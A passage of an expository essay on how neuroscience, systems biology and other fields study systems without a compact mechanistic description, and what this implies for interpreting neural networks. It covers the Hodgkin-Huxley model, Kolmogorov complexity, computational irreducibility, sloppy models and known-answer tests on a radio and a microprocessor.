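# Lessons from neuroscience, systems biology, climate science and economics for understanding systems with no short mechanistic account

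## What a compact mechanistic description is

A compact mechanistic description explains how a system's parts and their interactions produce its behaviour, and is short enough for a person to hold in mind and reason with. Neuroscientists have one for the nerve impulse, the brief electrical pulse that nerve cells use to signal to one another. Nobody has one for a large language model, an artificial neural network that writes text and computer code, although the engineers who train it can read every number inside it. Nor does anyone have one for a whole brain, a living cell, the full climate or a national economy, though scientists have short accounts of some of their parts. Researchers in neuroscience, systems biology (the study of how a cell's molecules work together), climate science and economics have therefore had to find out how much they can learn about a system without a short account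 of the whole.

### The nerve impulse

A nerve fibre at rest keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Sodium ions tend to flow in and potassium ions tend to flow out, but the resting membrane lets few of either through. A stimulus that pushes the voltage past a threshold makes the membrane permeable to sodium. Sodium enters, which shifts the voltage further and lets in more sodium. The membrane then stops letting sodium through, while its permeability to potassium, which rises more slowly, takes over. Potassium leaves, and the voltage falls back.

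Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, put this story into equations. They worked on the giant nerve fibre of the squid, using a voltage clamp, a device that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and records the current needed to keep it there. Their main equation gives the total current through a patch of membrane:

$$I = C\frac{dV}{dt} + G_{K}\,n^4(V-V_{K}) + G_{Na}\,m^3h\,(V-V_{Na}) + G_{l}(V-V_{l})$$

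Here V, the first of four variables, is the membrane voltage, measured from its resting value. The four terms are the current that charges the membrane, the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak. Each bracket is the electrical push on one kind of ion, and each G is a fixed conductance (the ease with which current passes). The other three variables, n, m and h, range from 0 to 1 and determine how much of the potassium or sodium conductance is available at a given moment. All three follow equations of the same form. For n, the equation is dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, where the rates α and β depend only on the voltage. So the voltage sets the rates, the rates change the available conductances, these conductances determine the currents, and the currents change the voltage.

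Hodgkin and Huxley fitted these equations to voltage-clamp records alone, then solved them for a fibre whose voltage was free to change. The calculated impulse travelled at 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 measured in the real fibre. The equations also reproduced the shape of the impulse and the period after it in which the fibre cannot fire again. Experimenters had seen fibres fire when a current that held their voltage more negative than at rest was switched off, and the equations reproduced this too. In the equations, it happens because the current lowers the potassium conductance and lifts the block on sodium, and both changes outlast the current. However, the calculated exchange of potassium across the membrane was too large, and Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for that.

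### Mechanism and coarse-graining

Philosophers of science disagree about what counts as a mechanism. *Thinking About Mechanisms*, by Machamer, Darden and Craver, defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many philosophers now accept a looser definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon is a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. This definition doesn't require regularity. The encyclopedia's example is the greenhouse effect, in which sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the Earth, the Earth gives off infrared radiation, and certain gases absorb it and keep the heat in.

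In this sense every working neural network has a mechanism. It is unclear whether anyone can describe it briefly, and what counts as brief depends on the reader as well as the system. In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Carl Craver points out that a complete description of a mechanism, including every relevant part and property, would be useless to people because they can keep track of only so many interactions at once. A brief description can also fail to explain anything. Balmer's formula, which Craver also discusses, is a single line of algebra that gives the wavelengths of light hydrogen emits but not why hydrogen emits them.

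The usual way to shorten a description is coarse-graining, which replaces it with one that has fewer variables but still predicts the quantities of interest. The nerve impulse is a good example, partly because the short description came before the detailed one. Sodium and potassium cross the membrane through ion channels, proteins with a pore that opens and shuts. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* notes that the 1952 papers never mention these channels. According to the history in *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective*, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann confirmed that the channels exist in 1976, and Roderick MacKinnon's group crystallised the potassium channel in 1998.

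A single channel opens and shuts at random, but a fibre has a great many channels, each responding to the voltage independently of the others, so their total current is very nearly smooth and predictable. Adding up several hundred recordings from single sodium channels gives a curve much like the current of a whole cell. This is why a few quantities between 0 and 1 can describe a large number of molecules. Levy argues in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* that this aggregation was the model's real contribution, and that leaving out the structure of the channels was a virtue.

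Craver disagrees. He thinks the equations only summarise the impulse, much as Ptolemy's circles summarised the paths of the planets, and that the impulse was not explained until the channels were discovered. He can cite Hodgkin and Huxley's warning that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the impulse equally well, and that the success of their own equations was no evidence for the molecular picture they had in mind. Levy answers with the next paragraph, where Hodgkin and Huxley say that fairly simple changes in permeability are enough to explain the phenomena. The two passages are compatible. The model explains why an impulse has its shape and speed, given how permeability depends on voltage, but not why permeability depends on voltage. A compact description has to take some facts as given, and for the impulse it seems reasonable to start from this dependence.

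### Inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of many simple steps. Each of its units, called neurons by loose analogy, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function. The numbers the units produce are called activations, and they differ with every input. During training, a computer program adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs fit the training data. The weights then stay fixed. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights.

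Engineers write the training procedure, but not the method by which the finished network solves a problem. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what these networks can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. Missing measurements do not explain the gap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that researchers still do not understand the system even though they know every weight, can repeat any experiment exactly and can alter any activation at will. The list of weights is a complete description from which a computer can work out the output for any input, but a person can do very little with it.

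Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour in terms of its internal components and computations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) repeats a comparison made by Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, between this work and reverse engineering a compiled program, which means recovering readable code from machine instructions. Researchers first look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something identifiable, such as a concept. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a feature is usually not a single neuron. Researchers then look for circuits, which are subsets of components and connections that carry out one computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposal.

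Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give an example of what such work can yield. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with the text that accompanies them on the internet, classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Ordinary reliability testing did not lead anyone to expect this. Researchers who studied the inside of the network found neurons sensitive both to images and to written words, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict. However, this explains only one behavior of one network, and researchers dispute how much further the approach has got with large language models.

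### Problem, algorithm, implementation

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed asking three separate questions about any system that processes information: what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. A supermarket cash register illustrates them (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). The problem is addition. The procedure might be the one children learn at school, starting with the rightmost digits and carrying, though a register that works in binary follows a different one. The parts might be gears or a silicon chip. Someone could know the position of every gear without noticing that the machine adds, or know that it adds without knowing whether it contains gears.

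Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the lowest level of a neural network as settled, since it consists of multiplications with known weights on known hardware. In their view, researchers still need to find the procedure the network follows. He et al. instead count the search for particular neurons and circuits as work on implementation, and they think most interpretability research has stayed at that level and neglected the question of what problem the network is solving. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because a researcher who has found the components active during a task may still not know the procedure.

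### Tests of understanding

Scientists use several tests to judge whether they understand such a system, and an account can do well on one and badly on another.

- Predicting new cases, which nobody used in building the account. The speed of the nerve impulse was one.
- Predicting the effect of an intervention. The poison tetrodotoxin blocks sodium channels, and anyone who knows the sodium-and-potassium story will expect the impulse to disappear. A barometer, by contrast, predicts the weather, but moving its needle by hand changes nothing outside.
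- Repairing the system when it fails, which requires knowing which part is at fault and what it ought to be doing.
- Replacing a part with a substitute built to do the same job.
- Rebuilding the whole from the account, as engineers can with a microprocessor, which is one reason why neuroscientists have tried out their methods on one.
- Stating the account briefly, and well enough to foresee roughly what will happen without doing the full calculation.

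The last test comes from physics, via the philosopher Henk de Regt. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) applies it to models of the brain. The 1952 account of the nerve impulse did well on prediction and brevity but offered little on replacement, because nobody yet knew that there was a channel to replace.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits from Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the results. Zador (2026) describes the experiment in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter. The network predicted the planets' later positions very accurately. The group then trained it further to give the gravitational forces behind the orbits, but its answers were nonsense, and the law they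 implied changed with the sample of data the researchers examined. The network could predict new cases without having anything like a law of gravity that would carry over to a different kind of problem, such as sending a rocket to the Moon. This is one network on one task, so we can't infer much from it about what a larger or differently trained network would do. But it shows that accurate prediction, even on cases held back from training, is weak evidence of a general law inside the predictor.

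Zador argues more broadly that understanding is compression. A good theory describes a large body of observations briefly enough that a person can run it in their head and try it on problems its inventors never considered. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, covers orbits, falling apples and tides. Zador's opposite case is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins extremely accurately but provides no explanatory model that a person can take in. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept the link between understanding and compression, but add that an explanation has to compress in a way that people can use, since a zip file compresses its contents without explaining them.

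A short account that people find satisfying may be wrong about the mechanism. Chirimuuta illustrates this with devices that read signals from the brain's motor cortex to move a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades researchers decoded these signals with a very simple rule. It assumed that each neuron's firing varies as the cosine of the angle between the intended movement and that neuron's preferred direction, and that preferred directions are spread evenly. Neuroscientists now believe both assumptions are false. The rule worked anyway, in part because the brain received live feedback and compensated for the bias that the second assumption introduced. Later decoders predict better but are harder to understand. Chirimuuta concludes that prediction and understanding trade off against each other, and that understanding often rests on idealisations that are not literally true. Craver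 would not count such a rule as an explanation, because he requires the parts in the model to correspond to parts in the system. Whichever of them is right, researchers have to test a short account of the mechanism by intervening on the system.

### Accounts nobody has found and accounts that do not exist

A short account of a system may exist even if nobody knows it. *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* recounts that Kenneth Cole and Howard Curtis recorded the rise in the membrane's conductance during an impulse in 1939 but did not identify its cause. Hodgkin and Huxley first thought that carrier molecules carried sodium across the membrane, but this implied a large outward current before the inward one, and their recordings showed no sign of that outward current. Physiologists had the measurements for thirteen years before they found a short account.

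This case may not generalize, because the squid fibre was unusually well suited to study. It was nearly half a millimetre across and could work in isolation, and its channels act independently, so their effects add up. A trained network may have no such advantages. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that mechanistic interpretability rests on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the procedures networks use to handle new inputs. They argue that the field cannot succeed if the conjecture is false, but they do not prove the conjecture.

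These four sciences are useful here because researchers in all of them have worked for decades without a short account of their main object of study, and have argued over whether one exists. Meanwhile, they have had to forecast, intervene and repair, and their successes and failures are on record.

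## Theory of when a short description exists

Most long strings of symbols have no short description, which we can show by counting. Suppose strings and their descriptions are both written in zeros and ones. There are two descriptions with one bit, four with two bits, eight with three, and fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ with at most n bits. But there are 2ᴸ strings of exactly L bits. Each description can stand for only one string, so fewer than one string in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself, and fewer than one in 500 million has a description at least thirty bits shorter. This holds for any description language, provided people choose it before they see the string.

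### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. The choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

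Nobody can compute this quantity in general, and people can only find bounds on it, as Israeli and Goldenfeld write in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. To see why it can't be computed, suppose a program could return the complexity of any string. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. If the two programs together took up less than a billion bits, they would describe that string in fewer bits than its shortest description. If they took up more, raising the threshold far enough would produce the same contradiction, so the first program can't exist.

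Any program that prints the string gives an upper bound on its complexity, but lower bounds are much harder to find. Gregory Chaitin used a variant of the same proof to show that no consistent set of axioms can prove that a particular string's complexity exceeds a certain limit. *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985) draws the related conclusion that no general procedure can find the simplest model of a given set of data. It is therefore hard to prove that a particular network has no short description.

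The count is also a poor guide to trained networks, which are not random strings. A training program computes the weights from training data, so the program, the data and the random numbers it used together completely describe the weights. That description may be shorter than the weights, but it does not explain how the network works.

Kolmogorov complexity also requires a description to reproduce every bit, whereas explanations usually leave things out. "A fair coin, tossed a million times" doesn't give the result of any toss, but it is all a gambler needs. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), like Zador, links understanding to compression, and points out that a conservation law compresses data by ruling out many otherwise possible outcomes. On this view, a system has a short account if enough of its behaviour follows a pattern, even if the rest is incompressible.

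### A terabyte in a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could distil an advanced model into an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is a billion times less. If someone could distil the model that far, they add, this might suggest that the model itself could be far simpler and more efficient.

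Requiring a mechanistic account to fit in one paragraph seems too strict. An engineer who understands a microprocessor knows how a few large blocks fit together and looks up the inside of a block when necessary. An account like that might fill a book and still be useful, if each part were short enough to reason with.

A terabyte is also only an upper limit on how much there is to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves report that models often behave much the same overall after researchers remove entire layers, and that identifying core features can compress models significantly. File size is therefore a poor measure of complexity, although neither finding comes close to reducing a terabyte to a kilobyte.

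The weakest step is the inference from a short explanation to a small model. A paragraph is enough to explain how to find any name in an alphabetical telephone directory of a million names. You open it in the middle, see which half the name is in, and repeat with that half, which takes about twenty steps. But the paragraph cannot replace the directory, because the numbers are arbitrary facts that have to be stored somewhere. Language models also store many facts, such as birthdays, spellings and the capitals of countries. A short account of the procedure that retrieves and combines them could exist even if the facts could not be compressed at all.

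A short description can also be inefficient. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program that tried every possible continuation would play perfectly, but it wouldn't finish choosing its first move in the lifetime of the universe. A large neural network can choose a good move in a second. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for running time, and a network may need some of its size to run quickly.

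The argument applies only to explanations of everything a model does. Explaining why a paper label makes CLIP misclassify an apple takes a few sentences, though they wouldn't be enough to rebuild CLIP. The size of the whole model matters much less when researchers want to explain one particular behavior. It matters more when they want to be sure that a model will never do something harmful, because the cause could be anywhere in the weights.

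Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. Programmers had tried hard to write such rules by hand, so this is decent evidence that no simple rules exist for detecting pedestrians, but it is weaker evidence against rules that nobody has looked for.

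Their best argument is that much of a model's complexity deals with edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where risks often arise. A short account tends to leave these cases out. So it seems right that no paragraph can fully describe a whole language model, but its main procedures, or any one of its behaviours, might still have short accounts.

### Computational irreducibility

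Even a very short description of a system may do little to help predict its behaviour. Wolfram illustrates this with cellular automata, the simplest of which is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each colouring, so there are 2⁸ = 256 of these "elementary" rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour's colour if the cell and its right neighbour are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. If the first row has a single black cell, successive rows form a pattern whose middle column looks random.

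Astronomers can work out where a planet will be in a thousand years without following it day by day. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, calls a system computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that predicting it takes almost as many steps as the system itself goes through. He argued in 1985 that a shortcut needs a computation more sophisticated than the system's own. Some cellular automata are universal computers, which means they can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given a suitable starting row. No predictor can be more sophisticated than that, so these automata have no general shortcut.

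Wolfram also suggested, without proving it, that irreducibility is common in nature. He strongly suspects that systems which look complex but have a shortcut are very rare. It is uncertain whether even rule 30 is irreducible. One of his prize questions is how much computation it takes to find a given cell of its middle column. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some very simple shortcuts, but does not answer the question. It shows that a machine with a fixed number of internal states would need at least 8,191 of them to give the colour of the cell by reading the binary digits of the step number, starting with the last.

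Universality concerns all possible starting rows, so a universal rule can still be easy to predict from some of them. Rule 110 is universal, but Wolfram notes that people can skip ahead a limited number of steps where the row contains only a few well-separated structures. More importantly, he points out that a short description of a rule does not guarantee a shortcut for predicting what it will do. Eight bits completely describe Rule 30's mechanism, yet nobody knows how to predict its middle column without running it.

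*The limited upside of interpretability* applies the idea to AI, arguing that an advanced AI system interacting with its surroundings will plausibly be irreducible, like an ecosystem. The most efficient way to predict what it will do would then be to run it in exactly those surroundings, and studying its circuits would provide no shortcut. A commenter replied that anyone who roughly knows how the board-game program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. The essay accepts that coarse-grained models can make reliable predictions, but says they will probably be narrow. One of its few examples of a precise success in biology is Fisher's principle, which explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many sons as daughters.

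Wolfram conceded in 1985 that it may still be possible to find questions about an irreducible system that take less computation to answer. Experiments can partly determine how often such questions can be found, and cellular automata are simple enough to search systematically.

### Coarser rules for cellular automata

Israeli and Goldenfeld reported such a search in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They grouped the cells into blocks of N and replaced each block with a single symbol, which loses information. Then they looked for a new rule that acts on the symbols alone and satisfies

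$$P(f_A^{N}\,a) = f_B\,P(a)$$

for every starting row a. Here f_A is the original rule, f_B is the new one, and P is the replacement of blocks by symbols. The equation means that running the original rule for N steps and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and running the new rule for one step. They allowed no approximation.

They found a coarser rule for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including some whose behaviour looks random, such as rule 146. If each block of three cells in rule 146 becomes a single cell, black only when all three are black, the result follows rule 128, under which black regions shrink from their edges at a constant rate. The coarser description omits the small-scale disorder, and the behaviour it keeps is easy to predict.

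Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic on a single lane. A black cell is a car, and it moves one place to the right if that place is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each pair of cells with one of three symbols, for no cars, one car or two, and found an exact rule for these densities. The new rule preserves the traffic jams but loses the positions of individual cars within each pair.

The sixteen failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour reversals. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that a search with larger blocks would succeed, but they could search exhaustively only up to blocks of four cells, which can already be reduced to black or white in 65,534 ways.

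The results are less impressive for automata that are known to be irreducible. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that had been proved irreducible, and its simple coarse version is trivial. Rule 110 can never produce the sequence 01010, so if the coarse version turns that sequence into a black cell and every other block of five into a white one, the whole row is white after one step and stays white. A universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Albert and Culik, gave a better example. Its coarse version has four colours that never change, and it represents three types of lasting structure in the original while ignoring everything more complicated. But Israeli and Goldenfeld had to fill in parts of the original rule that its designers had left open. Rule 146 is more interesting than either, but nobody had proved it irreducible.

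They also distinguish between two kinds of detail that a coarse description can drop. Some details have no lasting effect even on the original system. In rule 146, some blocks of six cells can be exchanged for one another, and the difference dies out after a few steps. Other details greatly affect the original system but not the coarse description. Changing one cell inside a block that is not all black can alter the fine pattern of rule 146 without limit, but it doesn't affect the shrinking black regions. So a coarse description can be exactly right about the quantities it covers and useless for others, which is why it may not help with edge cases.

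Israeli and Goldenfeld were surprised by how often they succeeded. With blocks of two, they could reduce about a third of the elementary rules to a two-colour rule, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour rules. They explain this using Kolmogorov complexity. A table of what happens to every combination of three neighbouring four-cell blocks has 16,384 bits, but a short program can generate it from the eight bits of the original rule. As the blocks get larger, the table becomes more structured for its size. They conjecture that this makes coarser rules more likely to exist, and their numerical experiments suggest that almost every cellular automaton has one at a large enough scale, though it may be trivial.

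This reasoning depends on every cell following the same short rule and responding only to its neighbours. The units of a trained network all have different weights, and many receive input from a whole layer. The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect an exact coarse description of a network, though it does show that complicated small-scale behaviour does not rule one out.

### Universality and sloppy models

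Physical systems made of different parts often have the same large-scale description, which physicists call universality. Suppose particles hop at random along a line, and each hop moves a particle one, two or three places to the left or right, with a separate probability for each of the six moves. After thousands of hops, the shape of the cloud of particles depends almost entirely on two quantities calculated from those probabilities, the average hop and the spread of the hops around that average. Someone who saw only the cloud could not work out the six probabilities, but would not need them to forecast how it will spread.

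*Invariance before structure* (2026) calls this parameter-space compression, because the behaviour depends on only a few combinations of the parameters. It treats coarse-graining, like that of the cellular automata, as compression of the system's states. Machta and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, found the same hierarchy of important and unimportant combinations in physical theories and in many-parameter models from other sciences. They conclude that this hierarchy makes simple large-scale theories possible in physics. They also warn that, while physicists have systematic methods for deriving the simpler theory, other scientists often find it difficult to do anything similar.

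Models with this hierarchy are called "sloppy", and researchers use the Fisher information matrix to detect it. Suppose a model with parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on predicts a set of measurements y₁, y₂ and so on, each with random error of typical size σ. The entries of the matrix are

$$F_{jk} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta_j}\,\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \theta_k}$$

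Each derivative measures how much a prediction changes when a parameter changes slightly. The eigenvectors of the matrix are independent combinations of parameters, and each has an eigenvalue λ, which measures how strongly a change in that combination affects the predictions. After fitting, the uncertainty in a combination is at best about 1/√λ. In a sloppy model, each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor, so the eigenvalues span many powers of ten. A few "stiff" combinations with large eigenvalues determine the predictions, while the many "sloppy" ones with small eigenvalues can change enormously with little effect.

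Two parameters are enough to see how this happens. Suppose a quantity is the sum of two decaying parts, y(t) = e⁻ᵃᵗ + e⁻ᵇᵗ, and the rates a and b are nearly equal. If their average is k and each differs from it by d, then

$$y(t) = 2e^{-kt}\cosh(dt) \approx 2e^{-kt}\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}d^2t^2\right)$$

The curve depends directly on the average rate, but on the difference only through its square, which is tiny when d is small. The curve with rates of 1.1 and 0.9 and the curve with both rates equal to 1 both start at 2 and never differ by more than about 0.005. Raising both rates from 1 to 1.1 shifts the curve by as much as 0.07.

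The matrix puts a number on this. If an experimenter measures the curve continuously until it has died away, with the same error throughout, the sums become integrals, and apart from a constant factor

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} \dfrac{1}{4a^3} & \dfrac{2}{(a+b)^3} \\[2ex] \dfrac{2}{(a+b)^3} & \dfrac{1}{4b^3} \end{pmatrix}$$

For rates of 1.1 and 0.9, the eigenvalues are about 0.527 and 0.0036, a ratio of 145. The stiff combination is close to the sum of the rates. The sloppy combination is close to their difference and is about twelve times as uncertain. For rates of 1.01 and 0.99, the ratio is about 13,000.

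So a scientist can predict the curve well without knowing either rate, but the predictions may fail after an intervention. Suppose a drug removes one of the two parts. A model with both rates equal to 1 was off by 2% for the whole curve at time 2, but it is off by about a fifth for the part that remains. How much this matters in practice varies. According to *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025), researchers first identified sloppiness in systems biology, in large sets of equations for how proteins or genes regulate one another. The individual rate constants were almost impossible to measure, yet the models often predicted new data well, including the effects of drug regimens very different from those used to fit them.

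Many models are sloppy because they have limited flexibility. If a model's output varies smoothly with its input, a few terms of a power series describe it closely, and each further term adds less. The model can then produce only a narrow range of predictions, however many parameters it has. Mao and colleagues describe the set of possible predictions as a "hyper-ribbon", which is long in one direction and narrower in each successive one.

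### Low-dimensional structure in neural network training

Neural networks are much more flexible than this. A large enough network can fit random labels, so its form doesn't restrict it to a ribbon. But Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, found that networks stay close to a ribbon during training. The researchers trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. They varied the design, size, training method and random starting weights, and saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave 151,407 models.

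They then compared the models by their predictions rather than their weights. Each model gives a probability for every category for each of 50,000 training pictures, so recording its predictions takes 450,000 independent numbers. The group measured the distances between models in this 450,000-dimensional space and examined how few dimensions would preserve them. By their measure, three dimensions captured 76% of the structure and fifty captured 98%. On pictures that the networks had not trained on, the figures were 63% and 95%. A smaller experiment with ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, gave 84% and 96% on training pictures.

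The networks also followed similar paths. Larger networks took much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster, and networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the others. A network's design affected its path most, followed by the training method.

Mao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the task. In pictures, text and sound, a few patterns of variation account for most of the differences between examples, and the importance of further patterns falls off steeply. For linear models, which only multiply inputs by weights and add them up, they proved that such data can keep training close to a few dimensions. How close depends on how steeply the importance falls off, the size of the starting weights relative to the true ones, and the number of training steps. Linear models trained on the same pictures swept out a ribbon similar to that of the deep networks.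 This makes the explanation plausible for deep networks, but the proof does not cover them.

Universality would be very useful for interpreting networks, because an account of one network might then apply to others. *Invariance before structure* holds that parameter-space compression explains why networks with different designs and starting weights tend to develop similar internal representations. The CIFAR-10 experiment compared outputs rather than internal representations, so it is not direct evidence of this. Networks could make the same predictions while working differently inside, much as the crab neural circuits that Eve Marder studies can produce the same rhythm with different settings.

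The experiment also does not name its few dimensions. The first roughly tracks how far a model is from the correct answers, but each dimension is a mixture of predictions about thousands of pictures, not a feature or a circuit. Because the distances are averaged over all 50,000 pictures, a network that behaved strangely on ten of them would usually have almost the same position as a normal one.

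## Tests on a radio and a microprocessor

A system may have a short description that researchers' methods would never find. Researchers can check a method with a known-answer test, in which they apply it to a system people already understand and see whether it reveals how the system works. Two well-known tests used an old transistor radio and a chip that ran video games in the 1970s and 1980s. The radio test was a thought experiment and partly a joke, but two neuroscientists carried out the test on the chip.

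### The broken radio

Yuri Lazebnik, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it. They had published more than 23,000 on a single protein, p53, yet its function seemed to him only to grow more mysterious. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Lazebnik suspected a flaw in how biologists approach problems. His old mathematics teacher used to recommend testing an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he chose a broken radio that his wife had brought from Russia. It had about a hundred components, roughly as many as the molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway, a chain of reactions that carries a message through a cell.

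The biologists in his story know only that the radio is a box that should play music. They buy many identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts by colour, shape and size. Then they remove parts one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios and examine the ones that stop working. This is ablation, which geneticists call a knockout and neuroscientists call a lesion. Someone finds that the music stops without a certain wire, which matters because it leads to a long extendable rod. The biologists name the rod the Most Important Component. A graduate student then finds a graphite object that some radios need instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. An engineer would presumably recognise the rod and the graphite object as aerials for different wavebands, and the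 switch as a band selector. The biologists have no concept of a waveband, so they can list the necessary parts but can't explain why the list changes.

This kind of work can sometimes repair a radio. If a part is red in the working radios but black and smelling of burnt paint in the broken one, replacing it with a red one will probably help. Lazebnik thinks these successes explain why drug companies are so eager to find a single target for each disease.

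The approach fails when the radio has tunable parts, as his did and as all living cells do. A radio can fall silent because several parts are slightly out of adjustment, even if every part is present, undamaged and correctly connected. Comparing it with a working radio then shows no difference in appearance or wiring. Removing the tunable parts from a working radio one at a time may show that it needs each of them, but not what setting each should have. Adjusting one part of the broken radio may not restore the sound if the others are still out of adjustment.

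A trained repairman could fix the radio, and Lazebnik attributed this to the language engineers use. They draw circuit diagrams in standard symbols and note the quantities that matter, such as a capacitor's capacitance rather than its colour. Anyone trained in electronics can read the diagram, spot a familiar module such as an amplifier, and calculate what the device will do. Biologists drew a favourite protein in the middle of the page with arrows to everything else, and could predict very little from these diagrams. Lazebnik wanted biology students to be required to learn a formal, quantitative language. When some colleagues objected that cells are too complex for engineering methods, he answered that an approach that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one.

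That answer seems right, but the comparison between the biologist and the repairman is not quite fair. Besides having a good notation, the repairman knows what a radio is for and which modules people usually build one from. Notation is also of limited use without information about the system to record in it. Lazebnik explains that his own radio stayed broken partly because he no longer had its circuit diagram.

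### Changing a system without understanding it

Fifteen years later another biologist, Sophien Kamoun, replied that people can usefully change a system they understand only superficially. In *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?* (Kamoun 2017), aliens study a smartphone until they have a perfect account of its electronics and of how it responds to its user, but they can't work out why the keyboard begins with the letters QWERTY. The layout comes from an early typewriter. The aliens make progress only when one of them collects many phones, notices that some keyboards begin with AZERTY, and finds that the layout varies with the user's language. Then she comes across typewriters in an antique shop. Evolution also leaves organisms with features that no principle of good design explains, so Kamoun wants biologists to compare related organisms as well as dissect one.

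Kamoun also argues that gene editing lets biologists rewrite a genome without fully understanding everything else about the organism. He regards the genome as the organism's software. Someone who writes an app has to know how to work with the phone's existing software, but not how its chips work.

Repair and explanation are indeed separate tests, since anyone could replace Lazebnik's burnt component without knowing what it did. However, phone companies design and document their software so that outsiders can write apps for it, and nobody has done this for genomes. Kamoun himself says that biologists can make only educated guesses about what to edit, by comparing genes and testing what they do. So he and Lazebnik agree that some understanding is necessary, but Lazebnik wants a quantitative account of the parts, while Kamoun thinks knowledge of the code and its history will often be more useful.

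### The MOS 6502

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) is a similar story by a neuroscientist. In it, neuroscientists investigate a computer using an electrode cap on its circuit board, a heat camera, and a collection of machines damaged by hammer blows. They compare 25 healthy computers with 25 that have a broken disk controller and learn to diagnose the fault in other machines, but they never find out how a computer works.

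Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this in practice on the MOS 6502, a processor that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in an almost identical version, Atari's games console. The Visual6502 group had already dissolved the casings of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced how every transistor connects to the others. A transistor in this chip is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage on one determines whether current can flow between the other two. The map contains 3,510 of these switches and 1,018 simpler transistors, whose presence the group inferred from the layout. A simulation built from the map calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run the original games.

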